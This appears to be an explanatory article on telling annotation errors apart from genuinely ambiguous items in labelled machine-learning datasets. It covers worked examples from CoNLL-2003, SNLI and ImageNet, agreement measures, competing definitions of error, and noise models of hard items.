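# Annotation errors and genuine hard cases: how to tell them apart in labelled data

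## How labelled data is made and checked

Labelled data is data to which people have attached judgements, such as a grammatical category for each word of a sentence, a verdict of "positive" or "negative" on a film review, or the name of the animal in a photograph. Each judgement is called an annotation, or label. Machine-learning researchers train and test models on labelled data, and in both cases they mostly treat the labels as the right answers. However, some labels are wrong, and some items have more than one right label.

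*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022), which compares programs that search datasets for bad labels, gives examples of both an annotation error and a genuine hard case. The error is in CoNLL-2003, a widely used collection of news stories in which annotators marked the names of people, organisations and places. In one story they tagged the South African city of Durban as a person, a mistake that a careful reader can correct. The hard case is the part of speech of "visiting" in the sentence "They were visiting relatives". It is a verb if some people had gone to see their family, and an adjective if the people were themselves relatives who had come to stay. Both labels are valid because nothing in the sentence shows which meaning is intended.

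An annotation error and a genuine hard case can look exactly alike in a file of labels. Both can appear as one annotator choosing one label and a second annotator, or a program, choosing another.

### From instructions to gold labels

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They found that projects generally go through the same four stages, though practices differ between fields. Teams first design the task, then choose annotators and collect their labels, then assess the labels' quality, and finally either improve the labels or settle on final ones.

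In the design stage, a team picks the items, fixes the set of permitted labels and writes guidelines that explain when each label applies. Guidelines for a complex project can fill many pages, while those for crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, often fit on the annotation screen. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend a pilot study with as many difficult items and corner cases as the team can find. The pilot reveals gaps in the guidelines before the team has paid for thousands of labels. Annotators then label the data in batches, and the team checks each batch before going on.

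Annotators may be experts, trained contractors, crowdworkers or, increasingly, AI models. Some people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues thought that AI annotators made fewer errors than humans, but that those errors were often harder to explain.

Careful projects collect several labels for at least some items. When the labels conflict, someone has to choose a final one, a step called adjudication. An expert can decide each case, the team can take a majority vote, or a statistical model can combine the labels. Voting is by far the most common. Among 591 publications that introduced text datasets, Klie and colleagues found only three datasets whose makers reported using a statistical model. The final label is called the gold label, and later users of the dataset treat it as correct. Many datasets include only the gold labels, so a user cannot tell a unanimous label from one that won by a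 single vote.

### Three labelling tasks

Much of the research on annotation errors concerns three tasks in language processing.

Part-of-speech tagging means giving every word its grammatical category. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (Plank, Hovy and Søgaard, 2014) gives the example "Noam likes social media", tagged as noun, verb, adjective and noun, though a linguist could also argue that "social" is a noun. Guidelines can remove some of these doubts. *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990) gave annotators of a large English corpus tests for telling adjectives from participles, the "-ing" forms of verbs. A word that can follow "very" is an adjective, as in "a very interesting talk". A word before a noun is a participle if the phrase can be reworded with the verb after the noun, as when "the ruling class" becomes "the class that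 rules".

By that second test, "visiting relatives" are relatives who visit, and "visiting" gets the participle tag on either reading. The sentence is still ambiguous, but under Santorini's rules the word has only one valid label. Whether an item has two valid labels therefore depends partly on which labels annotators can choose from. When neither the tests nor the context settled the tag, Santorini told annotators to write both tags with a slash between them rather than force a choice, as for "entertaining" in "The Duchess was entertaining last night".

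Named-entity labelling means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, give the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains an organisation, a person and a location. Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the CoNLL-2003 corpus by hand with these three types and a fourth, "miscellaneous", for everything else, such as the adjective "Italian" or the name of a motor rally. The English part contains 35,089 names. Reiss et al. (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, judged that more than 1,300 of them had the wrong label.

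In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction) or might be true or false (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". That pair comes from the Stanford NLI corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built with about 2,500 crowdworkers (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). Each worker read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

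The captions were meant to solve a problem with earlier NLI data, in which it could be unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe two different boats. Bowman and colleagues could not find a general rule that gave sensible answers in every case. Always assuming a single event, for example, makes a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch. Tying both sentences to one photograph removes most of the doubt.

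About a tenth of the 570,152 pairs each received labels from four more workers, making five votes with the author's own. A label with at least three votes became the gold label. All five votes matched for 58% of these pairs. The gold label differed from the author's for 7%. For another 2%, no label reached three votes, so the corpus has a dash in place of a gold label. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes a later, more varied NLI corpus that was checked by the same procedure.

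This process gave gold labels to both the soccer pair, for which all five workers chose entailment, and a pair on which they disagreed. The second pair has the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three workers chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The gold label is neutral, and by itself it doesn't show that the workers disagreed.

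### Measuring agreement

Teams usually judge the quality of their labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how consistently different annotators label the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators match. This percentage is misleadingly high when one label dominates the dataset, because two annotators who label most words "verb" will often match even if they pay little attention.

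Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two annotators each label 100 words as verb or adjective, with these (invented) results:

| | B chose verb | B chose adjective |
|---|---|---|
| **A chose verb** | 70 | 10 |
| **A chose adjective** | 10 | 10 |

They match on 80 words, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. Each of them chose "verb" 80% of the time. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "verb" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the words and "adjective" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which gives a chance agreement p_e of 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

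κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two annotators had agreed on 40 verbs and 40 adjectives, their raw agreement would still have been 80%, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa 0.60.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels and with ratings on a scale. Fleiss's kappa, a related measure, suits datasets like the Stanford corpus, where different workers label different items. Bowman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. Workers agreed least on neutral, the label for statements that might be true.

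Annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong. In one CoNLL-2003 sentence, the name "William Hill" has the label "person" although it refers to the betting company. Three annotators who had never heard of the company could all choose "person" because the name looks like a man's. A fourth who didn't know the company either would probably do the same, which would make the wrong label look more reliable. Rücker and Akbik (2023) use this example in *CleanCoNLL* to explain their relabelling of the corpus, which drew on information from outside the text. They linked names to Wikipedia pages, and the page for William Hill describes a company.

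Annotators can agree on a wrong label out of ignorance or, as Harvey and colleagues point out, because they share a misreading of the guidelines. Several of the people they interviewed knew that agreement does not establish correctness, but aimed for high agreement anyway because outsiders expected to see it. Low agreement does not prove that the labels are bad, either. The phrase "visiting relatives" is ambiguous, so two annotators who label it differently may both have done their work well.

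### Scoring a search for errors

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have written programs that pick out suspicious labels for a person to inspect. Three measures describe how well such a program works.

Suppose a program ranks ten labels from most to least suspicious, and the three at ranks 1, 3 and 6 are wrong. An inspector has time to check the top four. Precision is the share of inspected labels that are wrong, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Low precision wastes the inspector's time. Recall is the share of all the wrong labels that the inspector catches, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. Low recall leaves errors in the data. Calculating recall requires the total number of errors, which nobody cleaning a real dataset knows. Klie and colleagues suggest having experts label a sample very carefully and estimating recall from that.

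Average precision scores the whole ranking without a cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each wrong label. In the example, precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/6 at rank 6, which gives an average of 0.72. The score would be 1 if the three errors were at the top of the ranking and 0.22 if they were at the bottom. In a large dataset, a random ranking scores about the same as the proportion of wrong labels, so an average precision of 0.30 is far better than guessing when 5% of labels are wrong.

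Someone has to decide which labels are wrong before any of the three numbers can be calculated. Suppose the label at rank 2 belongs to the "visiting relatives" sentence. The same ranking scores 0.72 if the researchers count that label as a false alarm and 0.92 if they count it as an error.

Many of these programs rely on a model trained on the same labels they check. Such a model can memorise wrong labels and reproduce them, so researchers use cross-validation. They split the dataset into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine of them, use it to predict the labels in the tenth, and repeat this until they have predictions for every part. Each prediction then comes from a model that was not trained on that item. Klie and colleagues tested a simple method that flags every label on which model and dataset differ, and its recall on a set of film reviews fell by 0.64 when they left cross-validation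 out.

### What goes wrong when the two are confused

Suppose a team treats the split over "visiting relatives" as an error and changes every label to "verb". The votes were evidence that the sentence has two readings, and the correction removes that evidence. A model trained on the corrected data learns only one reading, and a model tested on it loses marks for giving the other. Sometimes a team knowingly accepts this loss because it needs a single answer. Rücker and Akbik always label airports as organisations, even in "the flight to Atlanta", where they grant that a reader might well see a location. Their rule keeps the corpus consistent, but the label on "Atlanta" doesn't show that the choice was debatable.

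The opposite mistake is to keep "Durban, person" out of respect for the annotator's point of view, even though no reading of the story supports that label. A model trained on it learns something false about the city, and a model that correctly answers "location" loses a point. Rücker and Akbik estimate that 47% of a leading system's apparent mistakes on CoNLL-2003 were correct answers marked wrong because of faulty labels.

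Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Harvey and colleagues discuss, found that managers often blamed all low agreement on annotator error, rejected the work of large groups of annotators and refused to pay them. Replacing the annotators could not fix low agreement caused by vague instructions or by items without enough information to decide.

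## What makes a label wrong

Labelling "Durban" as a person is clearly an error, but researchers define "error" in at least five ways, and the definitions give different results for less obvious examples. The choice of definition affects how many errors a dataset appears to have and whether hard cases count as errors.

### Five definitions

Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect if the item has a unique true label and the dataset records a different one. They call an item ambiguous if at least two labels are valid in its context, in which case choosing one of them is neither correct nor incorrect. A label is inconsistent if the item allows more than one label and annotators labelled similar items differently. In one CoNLL-2003 article, for instance, "Wimbledon" is labelled "location" in the phrase "Wimbledon champion Richard Krajicek" but "miscellaneous" in the headline, which calls him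 the "Wimbledon champ". In the rest of the paper, Klie and colleagues mostly drop this distinction and use "incorrect" for inconsistent labels too.

Harvey and colleagues compare a label with the instructions. For them, an error occurs when an annotator does not follow the instructions.

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, and human label variation as different labels that annotators gave the same item for valid reasons. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faults in the labelling software as examples of invalid reasons.

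Other researchers treat a label as wrong if it departs from the consensus of annotators. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had five crowdworkers review each suspicious item and counted the label as an error if fewer than three of them supported it. Consensus may be just a convenient substitute for the truth. *Discipline and Label* (2024) defends the stronger view that ground truth is itself "essentially a construct of human consensus".

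Finally, a label can be wrong because the annotator who chose it rejects it on reflection. Weber-Genzel and colleagues use this as their test for invalid reasons. Their annotators explained each label in writing, then judged all the explanations at least a month later. They count a label on an item as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accept their own explanation.

### Six test items

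These six items show where the definitions differ:

- An annotator who knows that Durban is a city aims for "location" and clicks "person".
- Every annotator takes a sidewinder, an American rattlesnake, for a Saharan horned viper. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found a photograph with this wrong label when they relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Non-experts can hardly tell the two snakes apart.
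- "Wimbledon" is a location in an article and miscellaneous in its headline.
- Annotators leave a rock unmarked in an underwater photograph because the water is too murky. Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, had 104 volunteers outline objects in photographs like this. The researchers knew where the objects were because they had pictures of the same scenes in clear water.
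- One annotator marks the comment "Whatever you say, boss" as offensive and another marks it as not offensive. The comment is an invented example from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The second annotator may have missed the sarcasm, or may have noticed it and not minded.
- A rule tells annotators to label mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and one of these mushrooms is in fact edible. A widely used mushroom dataset does put such species in the poisonous class, according to Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*.

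Applied literally, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Item | Differs from the true label | Instructions not followed | Invalid reason | Departs from consensus | Author rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on "Durban" | Error | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| Sidewinder that everyone misreads | Error | Unclear | Unclear | No error | No error |
| "Wimbledon" labelled two ways | Inconsistent | No error if the rules leave it open | No error | Depends on the votes | Only if the author sees both |
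| Rock hidden by murky water | Error | No error | No error | No error | No error |
| Sarcastic comment marked "not offensive" | No unique true label | No error if the task asks for an opinion | Only if the annotator missed the sarcasm | Error if outvoted | Only if the annotator later notices the sarcasm |
| Edible mushroom marked "poisonous" | Error | No error | No error | No error | No error |

### Unwelcome verdicts

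Comparing labels with the truth has the strong advantage of catching the sidewinder error. It also counts the missing rock as an error, although the annotators could not see the rock. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues concede that their clear-water outlines may be an unrealistically high standard for the murkiest images. A defender can reply that calling a label wrong doesn't mean blaming the annotator. A model trained on labels that leave out the rock learns to overlook rocks in murky water, however careful the annotators were. This reply seems right, provided no one penalises the annotators for such errors.

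A true label may not always exist. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth (the set of labels a project treats as correct) and could have constructed it differently. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. After the team merged the types into five, a new model reached 92%. Neither set of labels is right until somebody decides which differences matter for a purpose such as landing a rover. In a catalogue of Martian craters, "fresh" meant that photographs showed the site both before and after the impact. Some fresh craters probably got the label "not fresh" because no earlier photograph existed.

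These examples show that a label is true only relative to a set of categories and their definitions. But once people have fixed the categories, some labels can be better than others. For example, whether the catalogue contains an earlier photograph of a crater is a matter of fact.

The mushroom is a difficult case for Harvey and colleagues' definition, because the annotator followed the rule and the label is still false. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a similar problem in ImageNet, whose annotators judged one proposed label at a time and were told to ignore any other objects in the image. They could correctly approve "computer mouse" for a photograph that also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. Volkov and colleagues add that the proposed label typically came from the search term that had found the image, and often did not name the most prominent object.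 Harvey and colleagues could answer that their definition is meant to show what needs fixing. Retraining the annotators would not help here, because the rule itself is at fault.

People sometimes disagree about whether a rule is mistaken. Klie and colleagues call it inconsistent that CoNLL-2003 labels the football club Fiorentina as an organisation but the Japanese national team, "Japan", as a location. However, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, point out that the original guidelines required annotators to label local teams as organisations and national teams as locations. Reiss et al. changed the national teams to organisations. This removed an arbitrary distinction that models would otherwise have to learn, but some of the labels they corrected had followed the rules.

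The sidewinder example raises a separate question about what it means to follow an instruction. Suppose an annotator is told to name the species and sincerely names the wrong one. This is an error only if following an instruction means succeeding at it, not just trying, and on that reading the definition hardly differs from comparing labels with the truth. Harvey and colleagues seem to intend that reading. The people they interviewed mostly thought of errors as good-faith mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment from its keywords.

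If errors are defined by their reasons, a correct label counts as an error when the annotator got it right by luck. For example, an annotator who believes that Durban is a person might mean to choose "person" but select "location" by mistake. The reasoning is bad, but nobody would want to change the label. The working test that Weber-Genzel and colleagues use largely avoids this problem, because a label stands if even one annotator who chose it still accepts their own explanation. Reasons are also hard to use in practice, because few datasets record them and a sensible reason can still lead to the wrong label. An annotator who mistakes a sidewinder for a horned viper might reasonably write, "It looks exactly like a horned viper."

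Consensus fails when the whole crowd lacks the necessary knowledge, as with the betting company William Hill or with wild animals. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) reviewed 13,450 ImageNet photographs of wild animals with expert ecologists and found that 12% had the wrong label. In some classes, more than 90% did.

Voting can also misclassify hard cases as errors. Under the three-out-of-five rule, a label with two votes is an error even if the other three workers couldn't agree on a better one. The study also counted an image as a label error when most workers saw both the recorded label and the proposed replacement in it, although the recorded label was valid. In the rule's defence, the study listed these groups separately, so readers can exclude them, and for some questions, such as what the general public finds offensive, it is hard to see what the truth could be other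 than the majority view.

The sarcastic comment shows the advantage of letting annotators judge their own labels. An annotator who missed the sarcasm can withdraw the label, and one who noticed it and didn't mind can keep it, even against a majority. Annotators can also judge their own labels better than their colleagues do. In one item from Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, the premise was that newspaper preprints (advertising inserts) might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that they "can cost as much as $5". One annotator chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this explanation. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The first annotator seems right to have rejected it, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum.

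But people do not always notice their mistakes. An annotator who is wrongly sure about the horned viper will confirm that label every time. People also take back answers that were not mistakes. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who both change their minds between sessions about a comment that reads only "Oh, that's just perfect". Such a change is a sign that the comment is hard to judge, and the earlier answer may have been no worse than the later one.

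The definition of error can reverse a finding. Chew and colleagues analysed Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data under two of the definitions. When error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When it meant that the annotator later rejected their own label, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The first result follows partly from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. Even so, a team that measures errors by consensus will find them concentrated in its hardest items, which may not happen if it asks annotators to review their own labels.

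### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues count error as only one of five things that can go wrong. They compiled the list from their 132 publications, dated 1972 to 2026, and their ten interviews. The last column gives the number of interviewees they cite for each source.

| Source | What goes wrong | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | 8 |
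| Ambiguity | The instructions do not give enough information to settle the label | 7 |
| Impossibility | The item does not give enough information to settle the label | 2 |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | 9 |
| Identity | The annotator does not belong to the group whose judgement the project needs | 2 |

Identity is the least familiar of these. If a project sets out to record which of two answers people prefer, a label from an AI model is the wrong kind, even if a person would have chosen the same answer.

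The evidence shows that these problems exist, but not how common they are. The counts reflect what came up in interviews with ten researchers, all based in North America and five of them working in law. Harvey and colleagues also did not build the list by sorting a sample of bad labels, so it is unclear whether two people using it would sort the same labels the same way.

Much of the list has precedents. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a scheme by Sandri et al. (2023) that separated sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues say that, unlike earlier work, they distinguish ambiguity from impossibility, but an older framework, summarised in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), similarly separates ambiguity in the task from ambiguity in the input.

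The word "ambiguity" can be confusing here because Klie and colleagues use it for items with two valid labels, while Harvey and colleagues use it for instructions that leave the answer open. "They were visiting relatives" is a clear case of ambiguity in the first sense. In Harvey and colleagues' terms it looks more like impossibility, since the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to choose a label.

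### Do the boundaries hold?

The line between ambiguous instructions and subjective judgement is the hardest to draw. Suppose the guidelines for labelling names do not mention cities that stand for governments, as in "Berlin decided". Some annotators will label Berlin as a location and others as an organisation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* uses this example to show how annotators fill a gap in the guidelines with their own interpretation. The problem is ambiguity because the instructions were incomplete, but it is also subjectivity because each label depended on an annotator's assumptions.

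An experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how closely the two are connected. Sixty people, randomly split into three groups, all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group got only a short definition of hate speech.

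| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People with the short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Those with the short definition seem to have mostly fallen back on their own views. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but this doesn't show that unclear instructions were its only cause. The guidelines specified whose view of hate speech to apply, and annotators' own views may not have changed. Röttger and colleagues add that no guidelines can cover every post, so some personal judgement always remains.

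Harvey and colleagues suggest separating ambiguity from subjectivity by asking the same annotators again. Presumably annotators who answer from their values will repeat their answers, while those guessing at vague instructions will change theirs. This would often work, but not for "Berlin decided", because an annotator may privately settle on "organisation" for every such sentence. Their answers will look stable, although one line in the guidelines would have removed the disagreement.

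Error and ambiguity overlap too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* counts misunderstood instructions as a cause of error and lists clearer guidelines as one way to reduce such errors. If clearer wording would have prevented the misunderstanding, it is hard to say whether the annotator or the guidelines were at fault. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues deliberately did not tell their volunteers which objects to expect. Twelve of the 79 people who saw a clear image outlined the Lego baseboard under the scene, and the scoring penalised them for it, although the researchers call such outlines "arguably reasonable".

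Whether an item is impossible to label depends on what else the annotator knows. Volunteers who started with clear images and moved on to murkier ones outlined objects in the murkiest water considerably better than those who started with the murky ones. The murky images were the same for both groups, but the first group had a better idea of what to look for. Similarly, when a post contains a slur that its targets have reclaimed, the text alone may not show whether it is hate speech, but the author's identity might.

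The mushroom rule doesn't fit any of the five sources. It is clear, the annotators followed it, and it has nothing to do with their values or identity. Harvey and colleagues discuss such cases elsewhere under validity, where they explain that labels can be consistent and still fail to capture the concept they are supposed to measure. It would have been simpler to add a sixth source for instructions that are clear but wrong.

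### Wrong labels without a known right answer

Harvey and colleagues point out that a checker can sometimes tell that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a checker who can't name the species of a tree in a photograph can still tell that the label "strawberry" is wrong.

People checking a label sometimes reject it without supplying a better one. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, crowdworkers checked suspected errors by choosing the recorded label, a computer's suggested replacement, both or neither. For some examples, most of them chose "neither". Sometimes no permitted label is right. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the ImageNet images they relabelled contain nothing from any of the dataset's 1,000 classes, though each image is labelled with one of them.

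Klie and colleagues' definition has a small gap in such cases. Suppose somebody labels "visiting" in "They were visiting relatives" as a preposition. The word has two valid labels, so it has no unique true label, and "preposition" is therefore not incorrect under the definition. They can't have meant that. Defining an incorrect label as one that is not among the valid labels fixes the problem, and also covers the ImageNet images with no valid label.

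Wrong labels also differ in how far they are from the correct one. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, a 4 in place of a 5 may reflect only a slight disagreement about the boundary between levels, whereas a 1 in place of a 5 suggests that the annotator misread the comment or reversed the scale. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes neighbouring errors from distant ones because their consequences differ. None of the five definitions makes this distinction.

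### Who checks the checker?

Whichever definition a team prefers, another annotator has to apply it, and even experts can disagree. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), experts reviewed crowdworkers' decisions about suspected label errors and agreed with one another on only 79% of the items. The remaining 21% were categorised as "non-agreement".

CoNLL-2003 has been corrected several times, and the corrected versions still disagree. One team corrected 309 labels in its English test set and another corrected 105, and the two results differed on 276 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Rueda and colleagues had a single graduate student trained in linguistics adjudicate these differences. The student sided with the first team in 69% of cases, with the second in 27% and with neither in the rest. Rueda and colleagues later compared their own version with those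 of Reiss et al. and of Rücker and Akbik. The three versions disagreed on 802 tokens, more than the 457 labels that Rueda and colleagues had changed in the original. Not all of these disagreements are mistakes, since Reiss et al. had also changed some of the labelling rules.

Corrections to ImageNet's labels also disagree. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares several rounds of corrections, and for some images different teams supplied different labels. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and expected that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but new questions kept arising, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They first asked the annotators to label every visible object, then gave this up because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

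They also examined a set of unusually hard images on which their annotators and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, disagreed. In about half of these cases, the annotators admitted a mistake or added the model's answer to their own. This isn't their general error rate, because the images were so hard, but it shows that their labels couldn't be treated as final, even after training and careful supervision.

Asking annotators to judge their own labels doesn't solve the problem, because the second judgement is one more annotation by the same person, and a third might reverse it. The second judgement deserves more trust than the first only if something has improved, such as the annotator's attention or understanding of the guidelines.

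Some disputes can still be settled with new evidence. Volkov and colleagues confirmed that their snake was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, far from the Sahara. Another annotator would only have added an opinion about the same picture. The photographs taken in clear water provide the same kind of evidence about the hidden rock. Other disputes can be settled by someone with the authority to decide. The people who write the guidelines can choose whether "Japan" the football team is a location or an organisation, because the answer depends on what they want the labels to mean. But if a project asks how "Whatever you say, boss" strikes people, no new evidence or rule will show which annotator was right, and an adjudicator only adds another opinion.

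## Hard cases and legitimate disagreement

A dataset may contain many items as hard to label as "Whatever you say, boss". Its users need to know roughly how many there are and whether they harm the models trained on them. Two papers from 2009 address these questions with a simple statistical model, which assumes that annotators label hard items more or less by tossing a coin. Later researchers collected dozens of labels per item and found that much of the disagreement follows a pattern. Many of them also argued that the competing labels are valid.

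### Easy items and hard items

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, assume that every item has a hidden type, either easy or hard. All annotators give an easy item the same label. On a hard item, each annotator tosses a coin, independently of the others. The coins can be biased, and the bias can differ between annotators. For example, an annotator who leans towards seeing metaphors will choose "metaphor" on most hard items. The authors had noticed something like this in their own work on metaphor, where annotators withdrew some of their labels when they saw them again four to eight weeks later.

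Nobody can observe an item's type directly. If two annotators disagree, the item must be hard. If they agree, it may be easy, or their coins may have landed the same way. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the probability p that all k annotators agree on a hard item is

p = P(X_i1 = 0 | H) × … × P(X_ik = 0 | H) + P(X_i1 = 1 | H) × … × P(X_ik = 1 | H)

If each annotator labels hard items by flipping a fair coin, the probability p that all of them agree on a hard item is 1/2 for two annotators, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman use p and the number of disagreements to estimate γ, the share of hard items among those on which everyone agreed, which they call the level of annotation noise.

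The model also gives kappa a concrete meaning. Suppose there are e easy and h hard items, and two annotators agree on a hard item with probability q. Their observed agreement should then be about (e + qh) / (e + h). If everyone tosses the same coin, and the labels are as common among easy items as among hard ones, q is also the chance agreement in the formula for kappa, and

κ = [(e + qh) / (e + h) − q] / (1 − q) = e / (e + h)

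So kappa estimates the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.8, which most teams would be pleased with, means that one item in five is hard. How many of those hard items end up among the agreed labels depends on the number of annotators. These are the figures for 1,000 items and fair coins, with upper limits that hold with 95% confidence:

| Annotators | Items on which all agree | Kappa | Hard items among them, at most |
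|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.80 | 13.8% |
| 3 | 850 | 0.80 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 660 | about 0.64 | 5% |

The project with five annotators has the lowest kappa but the cleanest set of agreed labels. Its kappa is below 0.67, the usual threshold at the time, so a team that followed the convention would have discarded the whole dataset. To match its 5%, two annotators could disagree on at most 33 of the 1,000 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

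"Noise" in this model differs from annotation error. In the model, annotators never make mistakes on easy items, although Beigman Klebanov and Beigman suggest adding such mistakes as an extension. The sidewinder that everyone mislabels as a horned viper would count as easy, because nobody disagrees about it. A hard item has no wrong label, since Beigman Klebanov and Beigman hold that current theory cannot determine its correct one. They would keep hard items out of test sets until the theory improves.

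### What hard items do to a learner

Random slips do little damage to most learning algorithms, because they are spread over the whole dataset and largely cancel out. Hard items probably cluster, since certain combinations of features tend to make an item hard. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, asked whether this clustering could worsen a model's performance on easy items. They define the hard case bias, τ, as the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

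Items can be pictured as points in space, with a flat boundary separating the positive ones from the negative ones. A learner that minimises 0-1 loss chooses the boundary that puts the fewest training items on the wrong side, no matter how far they are from it. In the worst case, the hard items form a band just inside positive territory, with a thin strip of easy positive items between the band and the true boundary. The labels in the band are coin tosses, so negative labels may outnumber positive ones by chance. The learner then makes fewer mistakes on its training data by moving the boundary to the far side of the band, even though this puts the easy items in the strip on the wrong side.

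The learner will misclassify the easy items in the strip only if there are fewer of them than the surplus of negative labels, which is small. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 training items are hard. The difference between the numbers of positive and negative tosses has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39, so a surplus of 77 is about as large as is likely. Misclassifying 77 of the 8,500 easy items gives a bias of roughly 1%. The surplus grows only with the square root of the dataset's size N, so the worst-case bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With a million items it would be about 0.1%.

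However, finding the boundary with the lowest 0-1 loss takes far too long on large datasets, so practical algorithms use substitutes. One of these, the voted perceptron, was popular in language processing at the time. It goes through the training items one by one and adjusts its boundary whenever it gets an item wrong. It also keeps all its past boundaries, which vote on each test item.

This algorithm does badly when the hard items lie far out on the positive side. About half of them have negative labels, and each of these can pull the boundary far into the positive region. Easy items pull it back, but it is too far out most of the time, so most of the recorded boundaries misclassify a strip of easy positive items. The bias stays constant however large the dataset is, because hard items keep arriving at the same rate.

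Beigman and Beigman Klebanov proved this only for a simplified version of the algorithm, in which the boundary can slide but not tilt. They also placed the hard items where they would do the most harm. The result shows that hard training items can cause a model to get easy ones wrong, but not how often this happens, and it doesn't cover the neural networks that have since replaced the voted perceptron. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggest removing as many hard items as possible from the training data. A second annotator would expose about half of them. This is sensible advice if labels on hard items are random, but if those labels contain information about the items, removing the items loses that information.

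### Debatable tags

Plank and colleagues looked for such information in part-of-speech tags. They had between two and ten annotators with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, Twitter posts and transcribed conversations, using 12 broad categories. The researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines for difficult cases. For each type of text, they collected 500 sentences or posts with two sets of tags, then counted how often the annotators confused each pair of categories.

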